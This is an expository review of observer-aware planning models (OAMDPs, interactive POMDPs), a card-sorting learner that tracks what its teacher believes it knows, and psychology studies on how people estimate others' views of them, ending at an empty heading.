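A POMDP solver plans over the agent's own beliefs, whereas the beliefs in an OAMDP are the observer's. Many POMDP solvers also need a reward that is linear in the belief, but the legibility reward is not linear when there are three or more types.

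Miura and Zilberstein derive the OAMDP from the interactive POMDP by making five assumptions:

- The observer only watches and takes no actions that matter.
- The agent knows how she perceives and reasons.
- She sees every state and action.
- The agent also sees every state.
- The reward depends only on the state, the action and her belief.

Together these mean that the agent always knows exactly what the observer believes. In a full interactive POMDP, the agent would have to keep a probability for each possible model of the observer.

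The crosswalk example breaks the first assumption because the pedestrian is walking across the road. Miura and Zilberstein argue that this is reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to her, not the other way round. But the simulated pedestrian steps forward 90% of the time whatever she believes about the car. A real pedestrian who thought the car hadn't seen her would probably stop, which is one of the main reasons to care about her belief.

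### How hard the problem is

The published complexity results concern observers who update by Bayes' rule. Miura and Zilberstein prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy, including one that depends on the whole history, can reach a given total reward within a given number of steps. The result holds if the reward can be calculated using polynomial memory and the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the problem.

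PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them. Interactive POMDPs are harder still. Miura and Zilberstein cite work that puts their complexity at doubly exponential in the size of the problem. For a size of 5, exponential growth gives 2^5, or 32, while doubly exponential growth gives 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

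The proof helps show where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula whose variables can be true or false. The agent chooses the values of some variables, and chance decides the rest. Each variable has a matching type, and if the variable comes out false, the observer sees something that type could never do and rules it out permanently. Her final belief therefore records the value of every variable, and the agent earns the reward only if those values make the formula true. To plan well, the agent has to take account of everything her belief might record.

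The proof needs as many types as there are variables, so it does not show that a problem with two or three goals is hard. Even when nothing happens by chance and the policy depends only on the current state, deciding whether such a policy can reach a given reward is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

### Solving smaller cases

Miura and Zilberstein tried two methods on the maze, block and car problems. AO* gradually builds a graph of possible futures and finds the best policy if it finishes. UCT simulates many possible futures, favoring promising actions, so it gives a usable policy early but cannot guarantee the best one.

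Limited to 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO* failed to solve some problems, including the legibility task in the maze and the task in which a car had to show it was aware. It did better on the blocks problems, where it could rule out much of the search. UCT, with up to 100,000 simulations, improved on the ordinary task policy in every problem except an explicability problem in the maze, where the ordinary policy was already the best.

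The reported times exclude some of the computation needed to simulate the observer. Before planning starts, the agent needs the Q-value of every action in every state for every type. With two types, this means solving two ordinary MDPs, which is quick for a small maze, but the work grows with the number of types.

Longer plans were generally harder to compute. But in the second car problem and one of the block problems, the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps that planning further ahead added little difficulty.

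Rounding off the beliefs also helps. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) divide the possible beliefs into a regular grid and plan only for the points on it. One of their two algorithms works through the whole grid, while the other concentrates on promising states. Both have theoretical guarantees, and when the second has to stop early, it performs about as well as the existing method, which has none.

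Such grids work best with few types. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, two types give 11 possible beliefs, five give 1,001 and ten give 92,378. The planner has to combine each belief with every state, so the crosswalk problem, which has two types, would have 18,755 combinations.

### An observer who sees only part of the route

The rescue commander's cameras cover only the doorways, so the assumption that the observer sees everything doesn't hold for her. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*, extend the OAMDP to observers like her. Their agent tracks its own state and the observer's belief about where it is and what its goal is. To update this belief, it works out where an agent with a softmax policy could have gone from each place the observer thought possible, then adjusts the probabilities using the observer's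 latest observation.

The observer also learns from not seeing the agent. Suppose an agent heading for the middle goal has a 0.7 probability of coming into view at this moment, and one heading for the left goal has a 0.2 probability. If the observer thought both goals equally likely and sees nothing, her belief in the middle goal falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. In one test, the agent used this by staying out of a visible cell that it would probably have entered on the way to the middle goal.

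The extension does not cover an agent that is unsure what the observer saw, because Lepers and colleagues assume that the agent receives her observations too. They consider this realistic mainly when the agent can predict those observations, as with a fixed camera. But in one test the observer noticed the agent in a visible cell only half the time, and the agent still knew whether she had. A robot usually can't tell whether a commander has just glanced at her screen. Each time it couldn't tell, the number of possible records of what she saw would double, and the robot would need a probability for each belief those records might have produced. That would bring back much of the complexity of an interactive POMDP.

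Lepers and colleagues also let the hidden variable change over time, unlike a fixed type. The observer can then try to guess the agent's next action or position at every step, and the agent loses reward when her guess is likely to be wrong. The model therefore doesn't need a separate type for every route. The hidden variable can also be a fact about the building. If a robot reappears somewhere it could have reached only by passing through two doors, the commander can infer that both are unlocked without seeing either.

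The extended problem is still PSPACE-complete under the same conditions. Lepers and colleagues solve it with a version of HSVI, an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable reward and explores the futures that most narrow the gap between them. The algorithm stopped when the gap fell below 0.001 or after one hour. Predictability problems converged much faster than the others, probably because the maze used for them had fewer open spaces and so fewer routes to consider. Better starting bounds helped most with legibility and explicability.

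The test problems were small. Two of the mazes that Lepers and colleagues published are seven columns wide and seven or eight rows high. The table compares the average total penalties of the observer-aware agent and an agent that takes the shortest route. For legibility and action predictability, the total includes a penalty for moving.

| Aim | Observer-aware agent | Shortest route | Reduction |
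|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | 3.59 | 4.12 | 13% |
| Legibility, middle goal | 3.10 | 3.56 | 13% |
| Legibility, seen half the time | 3.02 | 3.26 | 7% |
| Explicability | 1.05 | 1.51 | 30% |
| Predictable actions | 1.61 | 3.41 | 53% |
| Predictable positions | 2.46 | 8.40 | 71% |

Lepers and colleagues emphasise a comparison with the softmax policy, which had a penalty of 6.76 for the left goal. But that policy makes random mistakes, so the shortest route is a fairer standard, and the gains in legibility over it are modest. Those gains also required longer journeys, which raised the movement cost by about 15% for the left goal and 64% for the middle one.

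All these figures come from the simulated observer that the agent used for planning, so they measure how well the agent influenced its own model of the observer. A real observer might react differently.

### Behaviour that fits the model too well

In some of the plans, the legible agent heading for the left goal goes to the leftmost visible cell and then returns to it several times before continuing. Each appearance makes the simulated observer more confident about the goal. This is worthwhile because the rest of the route is long and hidden, and any remaining doubt reduces the agent's reward at every step. When the route is shorter, the agent doesn't do this. A person who saw a robot repeatedly appear and disappear would probably wonder whether it was broken.

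The simulated observer cannot consider that, because in this task all her hypotheses describe an agent that is going to one of the goals and occasionally makes mistakes. None of them includes the correct explanation, that the agent is trying to inform her. Lepers and colleagues acknowledge that she ignores the agent's real objective.

The agent's plan was even stranger when its only aim was to make its actions predictable. It went into a dead end and kept trying to move down. The observer thought it was probably somewhere else, where moving down made sense, so she kept predicting its next action correctly. From then on the agent scored perfectly for predictability, but it never reached its goal. Including the usual movement penalty in the reward fixed this.

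### The assumed temperature

The agent also needs a value for the observer's temperature, τ. Miura and Zilberstein set τ to 1 for the maze and the blocks, following earlier work, and to 4 for the car, because its rewards differ by much more. Lepers and colleagues use 0.01. These settings are reasonable for testing an algorithm, but none comes from measuring the people who would watch the agent.

As with the rescue robot, a wrong value of τ can make the agent misjudge how sure the observer is. In the example with goals A and B, an agent that assumes τ = 1 calculates that the observer is 72% sure after two steps. If her temperature is really 4, she thinks an agent with goal A would go left with probability only 0.59, and she is 58% sure after two steps. She would need to see six steps to become 72% sure.

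The effect of a temperature also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose that τ = 4, the penalty for a collision is 1,000, and one of the car's actions is as good as the best one except that it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of hitting the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian then believes that an aware car is about 70 billion times less likely to choose that action than the best one. If an unaware car might well choose it, seeing it once convinces her that the car has not seen her, whereas a real pedestrian might just think the car was impatient.

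In Lepers and colleagues' mazes the problem is the reverse. They call 0.01 a low temperature, but the penalty for each move is also only 0.01. Turning back in a corridor wastes two moves, yet the simulated observer gives it a probability of at least 12%, which is higher than most people would expect for a robot. In the test of predictable positions, the agent stepped back once along its route. Lepers and colleagues attribute this to the observer thinking it likely enough that the agent had turned back at some point.

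Miura and Zilberstein can reply that B can be any function from histories to beliefs, not just a softmax observer. A designer could choose a B that allows for people's departures from exact inference, as Huang and colleagues' approximate viewers do, or one that represents observers who in turn model the agent's beliefs. This defends the framework well, but an arbitrary B could need a separate entry for every possible history, and the complexity results cover only Bayesian observers with a fixed table of probabilities.

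The agent also cannot discover that its temperature is wrong, because the observer in an OAMDP is passive. If she answered questions or stepped back from the kerb, the agent could learn from her reactions. Lee and colleagues' robot, by comparison, could correct its estimate of a viewer's beliefs by testing her.

Persiani and Hellström raise a different objection. They point out that an earlier method for legible planning, from *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020), gives the agent and the observer the same MDP. The 2021 framework partly answers this, because each type can have its own rewards and transition probabilities. It could represent a commander who believes the robot can drive over rubble. But if the robot does something impossible under every type she considers, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the update is undefined. To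 avoid this, the designer has to give at least one type some chance of surprising behaviour.

When behaviour is a poor signal, the agent could tell the observer its goal. The 2021 framework can treat a driver's hand gesture as an action that changes the pedestrian's belief. Miura and Zilberstein, in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, develop this into a model that plans actions and explicit messages together. A message may take much less effort than a detour, provided the observer understands and believes it.

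### Evidence from people

Miura and Zilberstein left tests with people to future work when they introduced the OAMDP, and Lepers and colleagues tested only in simulation. The most direct evidence about human observers comes from *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021), which reports "initial empirical evidence" that people can interpret legible behaviour better. This supports planning for legibility when actions have uncertain outcomes, but it is much weaker support for the particular observer model, since people might understand an exaggerated movement without reasoning like a softmax observer.

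More evidence exists for robot arms, which plan movements through space rather than policies for an MDP. Persiani and Hellström describe experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to act on their guess about the arm's goal. Legible movements made the robot seem easier to interpret, made the work smoother and increased people's sense of collaboration.

These benefits may depend on the surroundings. *Through the Clutter* tested planners for legible movement in person with two-armed Baxter robots. In a cluttered scene meant to resemble sorting tools, a new planner was significantly more legible than the leading existing one, but the results were inconsistent with those from uncluttered scenes. A simulated observer that only compares the costs of routes to different goals cannot represent the effort of finding the right object among many others.

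## Nested beliefs: a card-sorting learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it knows

The observer in an OAMDP only watches, and the agent always knows exactly what she believes. Neither is true in a card game that Callaghan and colleagues designed to study second-order beliefs. A person teaches a sorting rule to a computer program, the learner, by placing one card at a time, and the learner comments after each card. She chooses cards according to what she thinks the learner already knows, so being wrong about that can make her a worse teacher. The learner has to use the cards she places to infer what she thinks it knows.

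### A rule that is harder to teach than it looks

Each card has four classes of feature (colour, fill, number and shape), and each class has three possible values. A rule assigns one value of a class to bin 1 and another value of the same class to bin 2. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. Each class allows six such rules, so there are 24 in total.

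Suppose the teacher places only red cards in bin 1 and only blue cards in bin 2. Even if she rules out every rule about fill, number and shape, two wrong colour rules still fit. One assigns red to bin 1 and green to bin 2, and the other assigns green to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. To rule out both, she has to place a green card in each bin. If she thinks of the rule as "red here, blue there", she may not notice that anything is missing. She can try to end the session whenever she thinks the learner knows the rule, but if it doesn't, the session continues.

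### States that contain a model of another agent

An ordinary POMDP treats other agents' actions as noise in how the world changes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) replaces this noise with explicit models of the other agents. In its interactive POMDP, each state pairs a state of the world with a model of the other agent, including her beliefs, goals and what she can do and observe. Her beliefs may include a model of the first agent, which may in turn include a model of her.

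In the card game, a zeroth-order learner has only a probability for each of the 24 rules. A second-order learner also has models of the teacher, each with an estimate of what she thinks the learner believes about the rule.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's main example shows why such beliefs are hard to store. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player can open a door or listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. A lone player's belief is a single number, such as a 70% chance that the tiger is on the left. With a second player, the first also needs a probability for every number the second player's belief might be. At the next level, where the second player also models the first, the first needs a probability for every such set of probabilities the second might hold.

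Rounding every probability to a multiple of 0.1, as in the OAMDP grids, leaves a level-0 player with 11 possible beliefs. A level-1 player has 22 interactive states, because each of the tiger's two positions can be paired with any of the other player's 11 beliefs. There are about 44 million ways to spread probability over those 22 states in steps of 0.1, and pairing each with the tiger's two positions gives a level-2 player about 89 million interactive states.

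Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) show in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* that, without rounding, a belief at level 2 or above cannot assign a probability to every possible belief one level down, because describing those beliefs can take an unlimited number of parameters. A working system has to consider a restricted set of them.

Each update also takes more computation. The agent has to predict the other player's action from its model of her, then work out what she might have observed and how that would change her beliefs. If her beliefs include a model of the agent, the agent has to run another update inside the first, and so on down to level 0.

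### What a second level costs

Like Lee and colleagues' teaching robot, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's program uses a particle filter, but each particle is an interactive state. At level 2, each particle contains its own sample of particles. With 500 particles per sample, the lower level has 250,000 particles, and a third level would have 125 million.

Single belief updates were timed on a Pentium IV, a processor from the early 2000s. In the machine maintenance problem, two agents decide when to inspect and repair a machine that may have faulty parts.

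| Problem | Particles per sample | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger game | 500 | 0.15 s | 2 min 23 s |
| Tiger game | 1,000 | 0.33 s | 11 min 41 s |
| Machine maintenance | 500 | 0.45 s | 1 min 38 s |
| Machine maintenance | 1,000 | 0.93 s | 8 min 27 s |

A modern computer would be much faster, but the ratios are still informative. In the tiger game with 500 particles, adding the second level made an update almost 1,000 times slower. The table understates the difference, because level 2 needed many more particles to reach similar accuracy. In a larger problem, where a drone searched nine sectors for a moving target, a level 2 update took almost three minutes with only 100 particles.

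Planning adds to this because the agent has to consider how its beliefs might change after each future action and observation. In the tiger game, there are 18 possibilities per step, or more than 100,000 after four. Even at level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's program took 1.4 seconds to plan two steps and 19 minutes to plan four, and it ran out of memory at five. When it considered only a sample of the possible observations, it planned seven steps in just under 12 minutes.

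### Updating beliefs without planning

Callaghan and colleagues' learner updates its nested beliefs after every card but never solves the planning problem, which takes the most computation. It chooses the comment that seems most useful at the moment, without working out how a series of comments would affect the rest of the lesson.

If there is a card for every combination of features, a teacher has 108 possible placements under the red-and-blue rule. Looking three cards ahead would require considering about 1.26 million sequences of placements, before counting the learner's possible comments. The learner avoids this computation by not looking ahead, but this means it cannot choose a comment in order to make a later one easier to understand.

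The learner still has to predict which card each modelled teacher would place. In the particle filter, predicting the other agent's action requires the program to solve a planning problem for every particle. Callaghan and colleagues do not explain in detail how their learner predicts the card, but with only 24 rules the prediction is presumably quick.

*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a similar way to reduce computation. In one version, an agent keeps a fixed strategy for each level and updates only its beliefs about which level others use. In the other, the best strategies change with those beliefs, so the agent has to solve several MDPs after every update, and more at higher levels.

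Other researchers have reduced the computation nesting requires by simplifying what the agent represents. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that everyone can see the full state of the world. The number of planning problems then grows linearly with the depth of nesting, but the assumption does not fit the card game, where the learner cannot see the rule. *AutoToM* (2025) draws one possible state from the agent's belief and uses it to represent the belief at the level below. This takes little computation at any depth, but a single state cannot show how sure someone is, and the card learner has to compare degrees of certainty. A system can also save computation by merging models that lead to the same behaviour.

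Another option is to train neural networks in advance to propose likely hypotheses, so that the system has fewer to evaluate. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) do this in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*. In one test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks together, and Bob wants to either help or hinder her. To work out Bob's aim from their actions, the system has to infer what Bob thinks Alice wants. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible aims for Bob, which makes 90 hypotheses.

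With only six particles, the system was about as accurate as exact inference over all 90 hypotheses. The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time by itself, but using its guesses as proposals worked much better than proposing at random. Jha and colleagues created the training data with simulated agents that reasoned exactly, so they still had to do the heavy computation beforehand.

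### Two biases and how the learner detects them

Callaghan and colleagues' models of the teacher include two common departures from exact reasoning. One is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how similar it is to what they have in mind. A teacher may overestimate how much the learner can infer from a red card in bin 1, because the card resembles the rule she is teaching. She then keeps placing red and blue cards and neglects the less obvious ones that would rule out the alternatives.

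Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what one already expects, affects how the teacher interprets the learner's comments. She expects comments about red and blue, so she may not make good use of one about diamonds, even if it shows that the learner is still considering a rule about shapes.

The learner represents both biases with the same formula, which adjusts how likely an observation seems based on how similar its features are to a rule's. The formula represents representativeness by changing what the teacher thinks the learner infers from her cards, and confirmation bias by changing what she infers from the learner's comments. A parameter, β, sets how much similarity matters.

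The learner keeps several models of the teacher, each with a different value of β. After each card, it shifts probability towards the models that predicted her choice. Suppose an unbiased teacher would place a green card next and a strongly biased one would place another red card. If the teacher places a red card, the learner becomes more confident that she is biased and therefore probably overestimates what it knows.

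In their introduction to a collection of workshop papers, *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) write that cognitive scientists treat bias as evidence of how the mind works, while engineers treat it as an error to correct. The card learner does both, using the teacher's bias to work out what she believes and then trying to counteract that bias.

Callaghan and colleagues first tested the learner on simulated teachers. By the end, it gave the correct teacher model a probability of 0.9 when the teacher was unbiased and 0.99 when she was biased. The test was favourable because the correct model was among the candidates. The learner also raised something like a false alarm with the unbiased teacher. At the fifth step, it commented that she seemed to want it to know that squiggles went in bin 1, but the rule assigned diamonds to that bin.

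### "It seems like you want me to know..."

By default, the learner makes one comment about how confident it is in some part of the rule. The comment begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", followed by a statement such as "the Class is Color". The learner chooses the feature that would give it the most information if clarified.

If the learner detects a mistaken belief, it adds a comment about what the teacher seems to be teaching. For example, it might say "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and then add that the class could still be fill. The teacher can then see that the learner has noticed what she is trying to teach but still needs evidence against an alternative. The learner doesn't always make both comments because that could give her too much to think about.

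To decide when to add the second comment, the learner compares its own probability for a feature, p, with the probability it thinks the teacher attributes to it, q. For a single teacher model, the value of the comment is

p × q × |p − q|

If there are several models, the learner averages this value across them, weighted by how likely each one is. It makes the comment if the average exceeds a threshold that the researchers chose by experiment.

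Suppose the learner thinks there is a 40% chance that the class is shape, but estimates that the teacher thinks the learner is 90% sure. The value is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.18. If the learner is 85% sure, the value falls to about 0.04, because there is little left to correct. It is also about 0.04 if the learner thinks the chance is only 5%, since shape is then probably not what the teacher is teaching. The learner is therefore most likely to comment on features that it half believes.

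Swapping p and q doesn't change the value, so the formula gives underestimating the learner the same weight as overestimating it. But a teacher who underestimates the learner needs to hear that it already knows the feature, not that it is still considering an alternative.

### Reading beliefs from movements

The learner's method depends on people's actions revealing what they believe about an agent. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this in a simpler setting. They call a model "open-loop" if it predicts a person's beliefs from what she has presumably seen but never checks the prediction against her actions, and they give Huang and colleagues' self-driving car as an example. Lee and colleagues' teaching robot checked its estimate by asking questions, but Brooks and Szafir wanted to check theirs just by watching how people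 move.

For example, a person may walk close to a robot arm if she is confident that it will keep to its task, and give it more room otherwise. Given her goal, a program can calculate how likely her path would be under each model she might have of the arm, then use Bayes' rule to infer which model she has.

Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to move a character past a virtual robot to one of three goals. The robot stayed still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, participants learned how the robot would move, practised, and had to predict a move correctly. The researchers therefore had good reason to think they knew what each person believed about the robot. They used ten people's data to tune the program and tested it on the other 92.

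The program identified the correct model 45.2% of the time (25% by chance) and had it among its top two choices 78.5% of the time (50% by chance). It mostly confused the stationary robot with the one heading for a fixed goal, and the random robot with the chasing one. People could safely pass close to the stationary and fixed-goal robots but not the other two. A program that perfectly separated safe robots from unsafe ones and then guessed within each pair would be right 50% of the time. Much of what people's movements revealed may therefore have been whether they thought it was safe to get close.

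The program's nesting was much simpler than the card learner's. The person's model of the robot specified only how it would move in each situation and gave it no beliefs about her. The program also assumed that her model did not change during a trial. With four models and three goals, it had to solve only 12 versions of her planning problem.

Brooks and Szafir also expected that considering what people thought of the robot would help the program guess people's goals, which a robot might need to predict. The second-order model recovered some information about people's beliefs, but it didn't predict their goals noticeably better than a program that assumed people treated the robot as a stationary obstacle.

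### Thirty teachers and three learners

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people to teach the card learner in person. They excluded three who did not understand the task and two whose software failed, leaving 30. Each person taught three versions of the learner, in an order that varied between participants. They could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

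The second-order learner described above was compared with two zeroth-order learners, which could only express confidence in parts of the rule. Because the second-order learner sometimes made two comments, the researchers let the others do the same so that the extra comments alone wouldn't give it an advantage. One zeroth-order learner made two comments whenever the second-order model would have. The other did so at random times, so it was the only one entirely independent of the second-order model.

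The researchers left out a first-order learner because it would have behaved exactly like a zeroth-order one. A first-order learner would model what the teacher believes about the rule, but the teacher already knows the rule, so this would add nothing to the learner's own list of possible rules.

The main measure was how informative each card was compared with the best card the teacher could have placed at that point. After a single comment, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the random one (p < 0.0006). They also did so for the zeroth-order learner that used the second-order model's timing (p < 0.025). Since all three learners made the same kind of comment in these rounds, Callaghan and colleagues attribute the difference to timing.

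However, the difference may come from how the rounds were selected. The two learners that used the second-order model made a single comment only when the model detected no mistaken belief, which is when people already seemed to be teaching well. The random learner made single comments regardless of how well people were teaching. The next card would therefore tend to be better with the first two learners even if the timing of their comments had no effect.

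The results after two comments are more convincing. People placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the zeroth-order learner with the same timing (p < 0.0025) or the random one (p < 0.003). The comparison with the zeroth-order learner is fair because both learners made two comments when the model detected a problem, and only the content of their comments differed. For the random learner, the researchers left out the earliest rounds, when many informative cards were still available.

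People also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62, versus 3.14 for each of the other two. But they were not significantly more confident that it understood them, and many wrote that the three learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart.

The better cards did not clearly lead to better lessons. There was no significant difference between learners in how many unnecessary cards people placed after the learner knew the rule, how long they thought about each card, or how long the session took. There was only marginal evidence that people made fewer early attempts to end the session with the second-order learner (p < 0.1 across the three learners). They placed fewer cards in total with the second-order learner than with the zeroth-order learner that had the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall difference between the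 three was only marginal (p < 0.082).

### What the second level bought

Callaghan and colleagues attribute the weak results for efficiency partly to the simplicity of the task. Participants often found an adequate way to teach whichever learner they had, and many wrote that teaching became easier because they had worked out how to do it. This explanation seems plausible for a game with 24 rules. A harder task would leave more room for improvement, but updating the nested beliefs would also take more computation, a problem the researchers acknowledge they would have to address.

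It is also unclear how much the better cards depended on a second-order model. In the useful comment, the learner told the teacher what she seemed to be teaching and which alternative was still possible. A zeroth-order learner could say almost the same thing by naming the two rules it considered most likely. No learner in the study did this, so the benefit may have come from the comment's wording, and the nested beliefs may have done little more than determine when the learner made it.

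The study also did not check whether the learner was right about what people believed. The researchers knew the correct model for simulated teachers, but with real teachers they measured how people responded to the learner's comments, and a helpful comment could follow from a wrong diagnosis. Brooks and Szafir, by contrast, knew what people believed but did not use their program's estimates to help anyone.

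There is little reason to expect much benefit from deeper nesting. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cites simulations of negotiation and rock-paper-scissors in which levels above the second gave agents no notable advantage. It also cites a model fitted to data from many games, which put people's average depth of strategic reasoning at 1.5. But those settings are mostly competitive, so players have a reason to outguess one another that a teacher and learner don't have.

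*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes that an agent should stop adding levels when the next one would improve its understanding by less than a fixed penalty. In the card game, a learner that started at level 0 and judged each level separately would find that the first level added nothing and stop before reaching the second. The formal account always includes the first level, so an agent following it could still check whether the second was worth adding.

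## How people estimate what others think of them

Psychologists call people's beliefs about how others see them metaperceptions. People often form these beliefs during a conversation, while listening and working out what to say next, so they can hardly compare a whole set of models of the other person the way the card learner does. Experiments suggest that people often start from what they think of themselves and adjust it little for the observer.

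### One self-view for many observers

*Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) reviewed eight studies with 569 students. Some of the students lived together, while others met for the first time in practice interviews, mock dates or group discussions. They rated each other on traits such as intelligence or on how much they liked each other, and guessed what ratings they would receive.

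In the data Kenny and DePaulo analysed, each student rated several others and was rated by several others, because one pair of people is not enough to show why a guess was correct. If Jack correctly guesses that Jill likes him, he may have read her reactions, or he may think everybody likes him. Kenny and DePaulo used the social relations model, which splits a rating into three parts: how the rater sees people in general, how people in general see the person rated, and whatever is specific to that pair.

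Suppose members of a group rate how much they like each other, and the average rating is 6 out of 10. Ben gives people 8 on average, Cara gives them 5, and Ana receives 7. From these averages, we would expect Ben to give Ana 9 (6 + 2 + 1) and Cara to give her 6 (6 − 1 + 1). If Ben actually gives her 8 and Cara gives her 7, Cara particularly likes Ana even though Ben's rating is higher, because Cara's rating is above what we would expect and Ben's is below.

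The model splits guesses in the same way, which allows two measures of accuracy. Generalised accuracy is the correlation between how others in general see people and how those people think others in general see them. Ana raises it if she knows that she is fairly popular. Dyadic accuracy is the correlation between the pair-specific parts of people's views and of the guesses about those views. Ana raises it if she knows that Cara is especially fond of her and Ben is not.

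| Average correlation | General | Specific to a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Actual and guessed traits | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Actual and guessed liking | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Self-view and guessed view | 0.87 | 0.60 |

People knew much more about their general reputation than about differences between observers. One value of 1.00 inflates the general figure for liking a little; the other four average 0.34. Kenny and DePaulo corrected the correlations in the last row for measurement error, which also makes them higher than ordinary correlations. Even so, people's guesses matched their self-views far more closely than what others thought of them.

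The students also thought that they made much the same impression on everyone. On average, 55% of the variation in their guesses came from differences between students in how they thought others generally saw them. Almost none came from a shared view that some observers were harsher than others, although differences in harshness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the actual ratings. Kenny and DePaulo suspect that people can recognise a harsh observer but believe that the observer makes an exception for them.

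In effect, the students used one observer model for everyone. This takes little effort, because a new acquaintance does not need a new model, and it works reasonably well if their view of themselves is accurate. Socially anxious students expected others to think badly of them, and in the two studies that allowed a check, others did rate them lower (a correlation of −0.32 in both).

Kenny and DePaulo consider three ways people might use their view of themselves to guess what others think of them. People might assume that their personality is obvious to everyone, in which case they need not notice how they are behaving. They might judge their own behaviour and assume that others judge it the same way. Or they might work out how their behaviour would seem from the other person's perspective.

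Kenny and DePaulo slightly favour the last of these. They cite an experiment in which women received feedback on their performance in front of an observer. The feedback did not change the women's opinions of themselves, but they expected it to change the observer's opinion of them. If they had simply projected their self-views, they would have expected no change.

People could also detect some differences in how observers see them by noticing that their own behaviour changes from one observer to another. This should be easier in one-to-one meetings than in groups, where everyone sees the same behaviour. The dyadic correlations for traits average 0.23 in the three studies of one-to-one meetings and 0.07 in the others, though the two sets of studies also differed in many other ways.

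Another shortcut people use to judge liking is to assume that those they like also like them. The correlation between how much people liked someone and how much they thought that person liked them averaged 0.56, but the correlation between the two people's actual liking was only 0.21. The assumption works better when liking is mutual. Among students who had lived together for eight weeks, actual reciprocity reached 0.53, and dyadic accuracy for liking was 0.43, the highest in the review. The students may have learned to read one another, but they could have been just as accurate by assuming that their housemates returned their feelings.

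The evidence that people make little use of feedback when estimating what others think of them is indirect. Kenny and DePaulo acknowledge that none of the studies measured behavior or varied the feedback participants received, and that all the participants were undergraduates. People are also reluctant to tell others what they think of them, so the students may have ignored feedback partly because they received little.

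### The spotlight effect

People who start from their own view make a predictable error when something is much more noticeable to them than to others. In *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000) had 15 students put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which the researchers expected students to find embarrassing. Each wearer entered a room where a few others were filling in questionnaires. As the wearer was about to sit down, the experimenter appeared to change their mind and asked the wearer to wait outside.

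The wearers guessed that 46% of the people in the room could identify the person on the shirt, but only 23% could. People who watched a video reconstruction of the scene gave much lower estimates, so a mistaken general idea of how observant people are does not fully explain the wearers' overestimate. The wearers' estimates still correlated with the actual numbers, at 0.50.

Embarrassment could not explain the whole effect. In a second experiment, 15 students chose a shirt showing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King, and nearly all felt good about wearing it. On average, they guessed that 48% of the observers could identify the person, but only 8% could. Gilovich and colleagues suspect that these observers had a more absorbing questionnaire than those in the first experiment. If so, the wearers barely adjusted for it, since their average guess was almost the same as before.

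The effect also applied to what people said. After group discussions, 193 students overestimated how much their contributions stood out to the others, whether these were helpful points, slips of the tongue or potentially offensive remarks. As with the first T-shirt, they were better at judging how they compared with the others, and those who thought they had talked a lot usually had.

Gilovich and colleagues explain this as anchoring and adjustment. People start with how noticeable something is to them, then lower that estimate because they know others pay less attention, but they do not lower it enough. In the terms used for the rescue robot, they start from their own model and make a few corrections, rather than working out separately what the observer sees.

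Two further experiments tested this explanation. In one, 44 people wore a shirt showing the rapper Vanilla Ice, estimated how many observers had noticed it, and then said whether they had considered any other number first. Of the 30 who had considered only higher or only lower numbers, 23 had considered higher ones. Most participants also said they took into account how many people looked up or how busy those people seemed. Gilovich and colleagues are suspicious of such reports because people often cannot tell how they reached a judgment, but the researchers think people can report more reliably which numbers they considered.

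In the other experiment, people who entered the room immediately after putting on the Manilow shirt guessed that 51% of observers could identify him. Those who first spent 15 minutes alone in the shirt guessed 37%. Gilovich and colleagues infer that the second group had got used to the shirt and so started from a lower anchor. The result supports their explanation, but the experiment had only 30 participants, and the delay may also have given the second group time to stop worrying.

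Kenny and DePaulo found that people underestimate how much opinions of them differ from one observer to another. Gilovich and colleagues describe a study in which students overestimated by 24% how much others' ratings of their appearance varied from day to day. These findings seem to conflict, but people projecting their own view of themselves onto observers can explain both. A student who does this will expect everyone to see her the same way today, and everyone to notice tomorrow if she feels she looks worse.

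### The liking gap

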